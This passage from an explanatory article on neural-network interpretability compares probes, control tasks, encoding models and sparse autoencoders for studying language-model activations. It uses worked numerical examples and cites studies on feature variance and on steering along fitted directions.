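The control task can also change which layer seems to represent a feature best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe memorize their usual parts of speech.

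Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so no probe can do better than a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity was misleading for a probe that uses a prompt to get labels from the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information, so accuracy on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

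*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its errors, so a probe that memorizes thousands of words scores badly even if it is accurate.

Researchers still use control tasks on current language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model reach the answer directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. It scored the probes by AUROC, on which guessing gets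 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that the real probes used more than position.

A probe with high selectivity could be detecting another property that correlates with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

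Encoding models can also memorize, but how much they can memorize depends on the number of features. Suppose a text contains 10,000 equally common words and we assign each word one of 45 labels at random. An encoding model that uses these labels would explain only about 0.4% of the differences in activation between words, because hundreds of unrelated words share each label. If we instead gave every word its own feature, the model could learn each word's average activation and predict well in any new sentence made of familiar words, without any hypothesis about what the words have in common.

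### Does better prediction mean a better account?

Ivanova and colleagues argue that encoding models are more useful than probes for comparing feature spaces. A probe might decode two sets of features equally well, but the set that explains more of the network's activity is probably closer to what the network represents. For example, if features of speech sounds predict a layer's activity better than features of sentence structure do, Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the layer processes sounds more than grammar.

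This inference is reasonable when the feature spaces are similarly complex. Otherwise, according to the same paper, the more complex one will probably predict the activations better. Features that list every letter of every word in a sentence would almost certainly predict activations better than labels for sentence structure, but would tell us little about the network. A flexible mapping makes the problem worse, because it could compute the network's activations from the letters alone. The comparison must therefore limit the mapping and account for how complex the features are.

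Feature spaces can also overlap or differ in size. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* suggests variance partitioning for such cases. If the letters predict everything that the sentence-structure labels predict, variance partitioning will attribute no unique variance to the labels. It can't show that the labels are the more useful description of the variance that both explain.

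Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, explain the feature fallacy formally. A comparison of models fitted with ridge regression depends on their features only through

G = MΩMᵀ

M is a table with one row per input and one column per feature, and Ω describes how large each feature's weights tend to be and how the weights of different features vary together. G describes the responses that the model predicts across all the units or voxels, including the expected similarity between the patterns evoked by any two inputs. Two sets of features that give the same G express the same hypothesis, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

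Two sets of features that span the same space can still give different Gs, so the penalty removes some of the ambiguity. In a network, the penalty helps less as we add inputs. A penalty of 100 halves a single feature's weight when the sum of its squared values is also 100, as in the earlier example, but shrinks it by only 0.01% when the sum is 1,000,000. With enough inputs, two sets of features that span the same space will make almost identical predictions whatever penalty we choose. The clean, unlimited data that make networks attractive can therefore show very precisely which space the activations occupy, but can't show which features to name within it.

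### Could the description be complete?

Naselaris and colleagues claim that only an encoding model can, in principle, completely describe what a brain area does. An encoding model is much more likely to meet that standard for a network than for a brain, because a network's responses have no noise and the model could therefore reach an R² of 1 for every unit.

However, an R² of 1 is too easy to reach. Testing on new inputs rules out overfitting, but we could still use a copy of the network's own activations as features, which would predict the activations perfectly without explaining them. A complete description is useful only if it is also much shorter or easier to understand than the network.

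Naselaris and colleagues also write that the features in the best model would be a complete list of the features the area represents. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's result means this list would be one of infinitely many such lists. The list would also be complete only for the kinds of input we tested, since a unit that doesn't respond to English prose might respond to legal contracts in Finnish.

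Even an accurate list of features would not explain how the network computes them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider it an advantage that encoding models run in the same direction as the brain's processing, from stimulus to response. But that advantage is greatest when the model starts from the raw stimulus. If people label the features by hand, as they did for the film clips, the model leaves out the computation that turns pixels into "dog". A later section covers whether the network uses the features to produce its output.

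### The linear representation hypothesis

If an encoding model with features chosen in advance predicted a layer accurately, it would support the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. A layer's activation vector for an input s would then be approximately

a(s) ≈ b + f₁(s)d₁ + f₂(s)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, f₁(s) is the strength of the first feature in the input, and d₁ is its direction, a list with one number per unit. Apart from b, this is the linearizing encoding model in different notation, where each direction is a row of the weight matrix H. Accurate predictions on new inputs are therefore direct evidence that the activations have this form. A linear probe tests a weaker claim, that some weighted sum of the activations recovers one feature. For example, the probe for questions was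 almost perfect, even though that feature explained only 1% of the activity.

The weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, has good support. For example, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* mentions early word embeddings, in which directions represent relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The strong form is that all of a network's representations consist of such directions, ideally with one simple meaning each. A long list of examples can't establish the strong form, because researchers find the examples by looking for directions.

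A model may also not represent some features along a single direction. Suppose two units represent the day of the week as a point on a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced and Sunday next to Monday. If we number the days from 0 to 6 and use that number as the only feature, a linear model explains 33% of the variance in the two units. If we use the sine and cosine of the angle instead, it explains all of the variance. The activations are linear in these two features, but neither corresponds to "day of the week" by itself, and any rotation of the pair would work equally well.

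A network may learn some things without representing them as features. For example, a language model could have activations that represent the next word's first sound and the choice between "a" and "an", while the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound exists only in the weights that connect them. Because the rule is the same for every input, it causes no variance of its own for an encoding model to explain.

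Encoding models can support the strong form more easily than they can refute it. If our features explain only 40% of a layer, the rest may be nonlinear, or it may be linear features that nobody has thought to label, such as a count of steps in an internal procedure. Without any restriction on the features, the strong form is trivially true, because the activations are a linear function of themselves. It becomes testable only if its supporters specify in advance what kind of features should be enough, and how many.

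## How is an encoding model of a network's activations built?

Suppose a unit in a language model responds both to whether the subject of a sentence is plural and to whether the verb is in the past tense. We want to know how much each matters and whether the unit also responds to something else. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used probes to decode such features from language models' activations. To predict the activation from the features instead, we follow six steps:

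1. Choose inputs in which rival features vary independently.
2. Choose a layer, and a token at which to read its activations.
3. Write each hypothesis as a feature space.
4. Fit the weights by ridge regression and score the predictions on inputs not used for fitting.
5. Look for a pattern in the errors.
6. Repeat the analysis with shuffled features and with an untrained copy of the network.

### A unit that responds to number and tense

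In this invented example, "plural" is 1 if the subject is plural, and "past" is 1 if the verb is in the past tense.

| Sentence | Plural | Past | Activation | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks. | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The dogs bark. | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The dog barked. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The dogs barked. | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The best additive model is −0.5 + 3 × plural + 2 × past. Its squared errors add up to 1, and the squared deviations of the activations from their mean of 2 add up to 14. R² is therefore 13/14, or about 0.93.

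The errors are positive when the two features have the same value and negative when they differ, because the effect of number depends on tense. A plural subject raises the activation by 2 in the present tense but by 4 in the past. We can describe this with a third feature, the product of the other two, which is 1 only for past-tense sentences with plural subjects. The model becomes 2 × plural + 1 × past + 2 × (plural × past), and R² is 1.

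This perfect score proves little by itself, because the model has four weights, counting the constant, and could match any activations for the four sentences. We would have to test it on other nouns and verbs. The weight of "plural" has dropped from 3 to 2, although the unit is the same, because it now describes the effect of a plural subject only in the present tense.

The activations can also be explained without the product if the unit replaces negative values with zero. The weighted sum −2 + 4 × plural + 3 × past gives −2, 2, 1 and 5, and replacing −2 with zero gives the four activations in the table. If the unit does this, it has no special response to past plurals, and an additive model would exactly fit the value before the replacement. We can check by reading that value.

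### Choosing the inputs

Number and tense are independent in these four sentences, so each feature has its own share of the variance. Features are rarely independent in ordinary text. Suppose that in another collection, 40% of the sentences have a singular subject and a present-tense verb, 40% have a plural subject and a past-tense verb, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The table shows R² for the same unit.

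| Features in the model | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Past | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Shared part | 0 | 0.57 |

In the second collection, either feature could explain 57% of the variance. The additive model also scores higher, because the sentences it now predicts worst are rare.

Independence can make fitting simpler too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that is the answer, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Earlier work had found that the network's solution depends on these attributes.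 Their model of an activation vector is

a ≈ average activation + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where each u is a vector for one value of an attribute, such as "the answer is Mary". To estimate it, the researchers averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. They call the resulting set of vectors a supervised feature dictionary.

Averaging works here because the attributes are independent. In our first collection, the average activation is 3.5 for plural subjects and 0.5 for singular ones, and the difference of 3 equals the regression weight. In the second collection, plural subjects usually come with past-tense verbs, so the difference is 4.2, but regression on both features still gives a weight of 3. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend regression in general.

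Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, made every feature independent by using every combination of 77 occupations as subjects, 5 verbs and the same 77 occupations as objects, in sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The resulting 29,645 sentences make it easy to separate each feature's contribution, but a model that works on them may fail on text with pronouns, jokes or subordinate clauses.

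In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used more natural material, with audiobook recordings for networks that process speech and the matching text for BERT. To deal with correlated features, they left out one feature space at a time and measured the variance that it alone explained. This approach avoids artificial sentences but doesn't assign the variance that feature spaces share to any one of them.

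### Choosing where to read the activations

Language models that generate text compute the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it. A unit's activation at "dogs" therefore can't depend on the tense of a later verb. The network has processed both words by the time it reaches the period, and the period is the same token in every sentence, so differences in activation there must come from the earlier words. BERT doesn't have this restriction because it uses the words on both sides of a token.

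Zhang and McCoy used the final layer's activations at the period, which earlier studies had found to reflect the content of the preceding sentence. They also modeled three embedding networks, which turn a sentence into one vector, for example to search for similar sentences. Their encoding models used as features the words that filled the subject, verb and object roles.

| Network | Type | R² on new sentences |
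|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because nothing in their training explicitly makes the period's activations represent the whole sentence. The choice of layer may also contribute. The final layer comes just before the network predicts the next token, so some of its variance may concern what could follow the sentence. Testing the same features at every layer would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher who picks the best layer should do so on separate data.

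### Writing rival feature spaces

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) compared hypotheses about how networks store the order of a sequence. They trained recurrent networks to condense a sequence of up to six digits into one activation vector and then reproduce the digits from it, so the vector must contain both the digits and their order.

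Their encoding model gives each digit a vector, f, and each position another vector, r. For the sequence 5, 2, 4, the predicted activation vector is

M(f₅ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₄ ⊗ r₃)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The model adds up the results, and the fitted matrix M turns the sum into a prediction for every unit. This is called a tensor product representation. It is an additive encoding model with features such as "5 in first place", except that the directions for "5 in first place" and "5 in second place" are built from the same digit vector.

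There are several ways to define a digit's position, and each gives a competing feature space. To test a feature space, McCoy and colleagues replaced the network's activation vector with the vector predicted from those features and checked whether the network could still reproduce the sequence. The table shows the results for a network that reads from left to right.

| Definition of position | Sequences reproduced correctly |
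|---|---|
| Counted from both ends | over 99% |
| Counted from the left | 87% |
| Counted from the right | 11% |

As expected, the model that counts from both ends did at least as well, because counting from both ends includes counting from the left. The comparison between the other two models is more informative because they have the same number of features. In a second type of network, which combines digits in a tree, only positions in the tree worked well. None of the definitions worked well for a third type, which reads in both directions, but that network was also worse at the task itself.

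The same researchers then modeled four older networks that represent sentences. Features that listed the words but ignored their order often did almost as well as the others. For InferSent, the error with these features was 19% of the error when the same model was fitted to random vectors, compared with 16% when the features included each word's place in a tree. The gap was larger for a network trained to judge the sentiment of movie reviews, at 27% against 17%. These networks predate current language models, so the results don't show how current models store word order.

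Rival feature spaces may also differ greatly in size. Shen and colleagues found that word embeddings contributed more than syntax in BERT and in wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. But their embeddings described each word with 100 numbers, while their set of syntactic features was much smaller. In wav2vec2, the embeddings kept only about 57% of their contribution when compressed to 25 numbers, and 29% when compressed to 10. Shen and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same feature space between networks.

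In one such comparison, a probe of the original wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing speaker identity from the encoding model made its predictions only slightly worse, and removing the features for speech sounds made them worse still. In a version of wav2vec2 trained further to identify speakers, the encoding model explained almost none of the activity in the top layers without the speaker features. A probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers better than chance, although the sounds accounted for very little of the activity.

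### One unit, a whole layer or a direction

A model of a single unit is the easiest to describe. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe each unit of an image-recognition network as a weighted sum of up to ten named concepts. They object to methods, such as Summarize and Score, that look only at the strongest responses. In the network ResNet-50, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of the total effect of removing it. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so a description based on its top images missed the dogs.

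The researchers used SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to estimate how strongly each concept was present in a picture. They used a different version of SigLIP for the final test. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured activations averaged 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method. The averages for other networks ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.14, so most of the variance of a typical unit remained unexplained. The unexplained variance may still have a simple description, because the limit of ten concepts is tight and SigLIP can misjudge a picture.

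A feature can also be important to a layer even if its score is low for every unit. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, whether a sentence was a question explained only 1% of each unit's variance. But if we predict the average of the 1,000 activations, most of the unrelated variation cancels out, and R² is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. That figure applies only to the average, and the feature still explains 1% of the layer's total variance. The average is one direction in the layer, and researchers can also take a direction from a probe or an SAE, as long as they choose it on separate data.

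If we predict a whole layer, we also have to combine the units' scores. We could average R² over the units, or compute a pooled R² by dividing the total squared error by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, A with a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.9, and B with a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1. The average R² is 0.5, but the pooled R² is about 0.89 because A has nearly all the variance.

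| Version of the layer | Average R² | Pooled R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Unit B multiplied by 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The pooled score mostly describes unit A, but if we multiply unit B's activation by 10, both units count equally. The scale of a unit's activation can be arbitrary. If unit B replaces negative values with zero, we can multiply its incoming weights and its constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. This leaves the network's output unchanged but lowers the pooled score from 0.89 to 0.50.

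The average score isn't affected by rescaling but changes if we rotate the axes. In the last row, the two new units are the sum and the difference of A and B, each divided by √2, and we assume their errors are uncorrelated. The average suits questions about individual units, while the pooled score is sensible if the directions matter more and the units share a meaningful scale. Zhang and McCoy use the pooled score, so their results aren't directly comparable with averages over units.

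### Held-out inputs and controls

The test set determines what kind of generalization a score measures. Zhang and McCoy's test sentences were new, but with so many combinations, a random split still leaves examples of every word in each of its roles in the training set. A good score shows that the contributions of subject, verb and object add up in new combinations of familiar words, but not that the model can predict the effect of a word it wasn't trained on.

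They also ran a stricter test on the three embedding networks, in which some pairs of word and role never appeared during training. For example, "professor" could appear as an object but never as a subject. R² averaged 0.95 on sentences with these unseen pairs, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. A model with a separate yes-or-no feature for each pair would have no data to learn a weight for "professor as subject", but the tensor product model can combine what it has learned about professors with what it has learned about subjects. The high score is partly due to the rest of each sentence, which was usually familiar. Both scores were also higher than in the main experiment, although the paper reports the same settings, so the small difference between them is more informative than their exact values.

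For number and tense, we should hold out whole nouns and verbs, because the model can otherwise benefit from accidental differences between words. We can measure this effect by shuffling the labels between nouns, so that each noun has the same random label in all its sentences, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. With 20 noun forms, a random yes-or-no label explains on average 1/19, or about 5%, of the variance between the nouns' average activations. Shuffling the labels sentence by sentence would miss this effect, because the same noun would get different labels.

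Some features rule out a stricter test. Shen and colleagues used one yes-or-no feature for each speaker, so their test recordings had to come from speakers in the training set, because a new speaker would have no fitted weight. They also found that shuffling a feature space, which keeps the number of features the same, gave nearly the same results as removing it. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the missing information and not from having fewer features.

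Another control is an untrained copy of the network, which shows how well the features predict activations before any learning. Even before training, features for token identity and position predict the input to GPT-2's first layer perfectly, because that input is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. A high score for these features in an early layer may therefore reflect how the network is built more than what it has learned.

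Plural should behave differently because, if "dog" and "dogs" are single tokens, their embeddings are unrelated before training. An encoding model fitted to some nouns then shouldn't predict the effect of plural on others. If it can in the trained network, training is the likely reason. Shen and colleagues didn't include an untrained network, so we don't know how much of the contribution of word embeddings in BERT depends on training. Few studies so far have fitted encoding models to language models, compared with those that have used probes. Shen and colleagues studied BERT and other small networks, while Zhang and McCoy studied newer language models but used very simple sentences.

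### Interpreting the errors

Without measurement noise, a pattern in the errors always has a cause in the input or the model. We can sort the inputs by their errors, average the errors for each combination of features, and add a feature if we find a pattern. Since we chose the new feature by looking at the errors, we have to test it on new inputs.

Larger errors don't always affect the network's output more. Zhang and McCoy repeated the digit experiment with several kinds of recurrent network, again leaving some pairs of digit and position out of the fitting. For a simple recurrent network that reversed sequences, R² was 0.82 on sequences with unseen pairs, but the network produced the right answer every time from the predicted vectors. For another kind of recurrent network that copied sequences, R² was 0.90, but only 82% of the answers were right. The errors for the first network were larger,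 but they were in directions that didn't affect its output.

Makelov and colleagues also judged their models by the network's behavior. They replaced GPT-2's activations with their average plus three attribute vectors, and the network still performed the task well. They could also swap one name for another by subtracting the first name's vector and adding the second's. More than 80% of the time, the result agreed with that of inserting activations from a sentence that contained the other name. The choice of attributes was crucial, and none of the other sets they tried worked better.

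### How a sparse autoencoder differs

An SAE can look like an encoding model, because its output half has the same form as the sum of features and directions in the previous section:

a ≈ b + z₁(a)d₁ + z₂(a)d₂ + …

An encoding model computes the strength of each feature, f(s), from the network's input, s, using a rule that the researcher fixed in advance. The input half of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead computes each strength, z, from the activations that the SAE then reconstructs. The SAE also learns its features.

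Good reconstruction therefore doesn't test a hypothesis about the input. For the unit that responds to number and tense, an SAE could reach an R² of 1 by using the activation itself as its only feature, with strengths of 0, 2, 1 and 5. The feature would be strongest for "The dogs barked", so someone might name it "past plural". But R² would also be 1 if the unit had responded to the number of letters in the sentence instead.

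Zhang and McCoy's results show how large the difference can be. They used their fitted encoding models to build SAEs with 159 features, one for each pair of word and role, such as "chef as subject". We can therefore compare the values each named feature gets from the words with those it gets from the activations.

| Language model | R², values from the words | R², values from the activations |
|---|---|---|
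| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Zhang and McCoy point out that their encoding model treats each pair as present or absent, while in an SAE it can have any strength. This difference probably explains much of the gap, but it also lets a feature carry information that isn't in its name. For example, the strength of "chef as subject" might vary with the verb. Apart from the step that removes negative values, the constructed SAE keeps only the part of the activation vector that lies along 159 directions. The second column shows that this part contains nearly all the variance, but only the first column tests whether the words determine the activations as the encoding model assumes.

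We can test an SAE feature as a hypothesis about the input by describing it in words, labeling new inputs by that description, and predicting activations from the labels. Predicting voxel responses from SAE features, as Lepori and colleagues did, is also a real test because the feature strengths come from the language model, not the brain recordings.

The main advantage of SAEs is that they can find features nobody has thought of, but they can also miss features that matter. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2's activations for their task. In one part of the network, both names affected the output about equally, yet the SAEs learned clear features for the answer and few for the repeated name. The attribute vectors for the answer were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank the answer's contribution to the activations, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. An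 encoding model that includes both names doesn't have this problem, because each feature it includes gets its own weight.

The SAEs were also worse than the supervised dictionary at changing names in the network. SAEs trained on general web text did no better at this than SAEs trained on the task with their output directions fixed at random. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might narrow the gap.

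### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and some of the error may remain even as SAEs get larger. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the activation vector, then tried to predict the resulting error vector with a linear map from the original activations.

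The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, averaged over units, depending on the SAE. A linear model of the error's size explained more of its variance, 70–95% in most cases. One possible reason the errors are predictable is that the SAE lacks some features. A missing feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can often recover it from the activations. Engels and colleagues found that another possible cause, SAEs reconstructing known features too weakly, wasn't the main one.

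The predictable share of the error shrank as SAEs got wider, as we would expect if they were learning the missing features. In the middle layers, the part that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided that the number of features active at once stayed about the same. New SAEs trained on this part had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

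When the researchers put SAE reconstructions back into the network, both parts of the error made the network's predictions worse in proportion to their size. A better method of choosing the feature strengths reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, while using SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more. If the trend continues, making SAEs wider won't remove the unpredictable part, but this is an extrapolation from SAEs released in 2024.

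An encoding model could help identify what the SAE misses, because we can use the SAE's error vector as the response to predict. For example, if the product of plural and past predicted the errors on new sentences, we would know that the SAE had missed some of the interaction between number and tense.

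## Does good prediction show that the system uses the feature?

An accurate encoding model shows that a feature predicts activity. This is easy to confuse with two other claims, that a probe can decode the feature from the activity and that the system's behavior depends on the feature. A small invented layer shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false.

### Prediction, readout and use

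Suppose a layer's activation vector is

3a·u + 0.5b·v

Here a and b are features of the input, each independently +1 or −1 at random. The directions u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The rest of the network outputs the product ab.

The layer's total variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. Feature a accounts for 9 of this, so an encoding model with only a has an R² of about 0.97, while one with only b has about 0.03. The output depends equally on both features, and someone who knows only one of them can do no better than guess it. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the R² values that b is unimportant. A probe can also read out both features perfectly, because there is no noise to hide the small signal along v.

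If we add a third feature, c, which the rest of the network does not use, the layer becomes 3a·u + 0.5b·v + 2c·w, where w is at right angles to u and v.

| Feature | Share of the layer's variance | Accuracy of a linear probe | Does reversing it reverse the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 68% | 100% | always |
| b | 2% | 100% | always |
| c | 30% | 100% | never |

By variance, c looks much more important than b. The probes work equally well for all three features, and only the last column shows which ones the output depends on. The three features are independent, so this problem is different from the one with correlated features discussed earlier.

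The layer's activations completely determine the product ab, but ab explains none of the layer's variance, and no linear probe can classify it correctly more than 75% of the time.

### Equal roles, unequal shares of variance

Trained networks can represent features just as unevenly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks with a separate output for each of several independent input features, so all the features had the same role by design.

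In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a four-layer network received 32 numbers, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. After training, the network output both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then fitted an encoding model for each feature, using linear regression to predict the activations just before the output. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in these activations, and the hard one only around 5%. Even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy one tended to explain more of the variance.

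One cause was the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can detect that exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns of activity, and much of that activity may not vary with the feature's value. To capture it, the researchers gave the regression a separate feature for every possible pattern of the relevant inputs (16 features for four inputs). This change alone left a large gap, but it disappeared when the network had also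 learned the hard feature first. An encoding model that includes only the hard feature itself can therefore miss much of the activity involved in computing it.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, partly because the variance a feature produces depends on how often it is present. If two yes-or-no features shift the activations by the same amount, one present in 10% of inputs produces only 36% as much variance as one present in half of them (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5). In transformers, features that the network output earlier explained more variance, as did features with more possible values. For instance, the identity of a noun explained more than whether the noun was plural.

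The bias sometimes favors harder features. Some image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color faster. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by simply giving complex features more credit. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the exact shares may not apply to large language models.

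### What the imbalance does to other analyses

PCA finds the easy feature first because that feature has the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's activations, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training penalizes squared reconstruction error, which favors high-variance features.

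Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their units. Researchers measure how much each system's activity differs between every pair of inputs, then correlate the two sets of differences. In our two-feature layer, inputs that differ only in a are 6 apart, and inputs that differ only in b are 1 apart, so RSA would mostly test whether the other system also separates inputs by a.

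In one such comparison, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained on the easy task alone and very different from one trained on the hard task alone. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

The 2025 paper suggests that this could help explain why very different networks predict the brain about equally well, because simple features that all of them share may dominate the scores. It also criticizes noise ceilings based on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Two people might compute the same thing with incompatible patterns of activity, so a model could reach such a ceiling while missing that computation in both. The ceilings in the film experiment avoid this problem because they come from repeated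 viewings by the same person. Whether brains share the networks' bias is unknown, since brains learn differently and have to save energy.

### Computing with encrypted values

In the most extreme case, a system computes with a feature that nobody can read from its activity. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it.

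A toy version uses the features from our example. Instead of a and b, the layer contains ak and bm, where k and m are secret keys that are each +1 or −1 at random for every input. Whatever the value of a, ak is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Feature a therefore explains none of the layer's variance, and no probe of this layer can recover it, however flexible the probe is. But

(ak)(bm) = (ab)(km)

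so a later step that has the combined key, km, can multiply by it and obtain ab. Reversing the sign of ak still reverses the output. The output depends on a, even though an encoding model and a probe would both miss it.

This toy version can only multiply signs, while full homomorphic encryption allows any calculation built from additions and multiplications. The example shows that a system can compute with features that aren't readable, but not that brains or language models are likely to do so. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such limits may push learning systems toward simpler formats.

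### Representation with a capital R

*Representation with a capital 'R'*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, proposes separate terms for information that is present in a system and information that the system uses. A lowercase "representation" is any encoding of information in activity, which is roughly the minimal sense of "represents" introduced at the start. A capitalized "Representation" is information with a functional role in the system. For example, researchers can decode houses and chairs from the activity of face-selective neurons. If the brain doesn't use that activity to recognize chairs, the activity isn't a Representation of chairs. The layer in our example represents a, b and c, but it Represents only a and b.

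They object that good prediction by an encoding model establishes only the lowercase kind. The fitted mapping can recombine a network's units in ways the network never does, and two mappings that predict equally well can imply different things about how the system works.

Researchers used activations from a single layer of AlexNet to predict the average response of one person's face area to photographs. They fitted two models, one with ridge regression and the other with the lasso, allowing only positive weights in the lasso model. Both predicted responses to 1,000 held-out photographs about equally well. For each model, the researchers then switched off the 1% of AlexNet's units with the largest weights and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognizing each of 1,000 categories. The drops in recognition for the two models had a correlation of only 0.149 across categories. With the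 lasso model's units switched off, several of the worst-affected categories, such as trombones, had pictures that included faces. With the ridge model's units switched off, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles.

The demonstration shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly. But the damage was to AlexNet, so the result doesn't show which model describes the brain correctly. Some of the difference could arise because ridge regression tends to spread its weights over many units, so the top 1% of units probably contribute less to its predictions than to the lasso model's.

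### Changing activations along a fitted direction

We can test directly whether a neural network uses a feature. The encoding model predicts one activation vector when the feature is present and another when it is absent. We add their difference to the activations for a real input, or subtract it, and run the remaining layers. If the network uses the feature, the relevant output should change more than when we add a random vector of the same size.

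Lampinen and colleagues did this with the network that was trained to output both an easy and a hard feature. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction could reverse the easy answer for every test input without changing any hard answers. The hard feature's direction worked the same way, except that extremely large changes also affected the easy answers. Reversing the hard answers took smaller changes, as we would expect from the hard feature's smaller share of the variance.

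The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it. In the earlier example, unit A carries a question signal plus a topic signal, and unit B carries only the topic signal. An encoding model's direction for questions is (1, 0), while the best probe's is (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the question signal by 1 and leaves the topic signal unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises the question signal by 2 but also lowers the topic signal by 1, even though we meant to change only the question signal.

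The two directions also differ in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared them for 150 probes by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It compared each probe's weights with the probe's activation pattern, which describes how the activations vary with the probe's output. The median cosine was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The activation patterns were almost identical to the difference between the two classes' average activations (median cosine 0.99), which is the encoding model's direction for a single yes-or-no feature.

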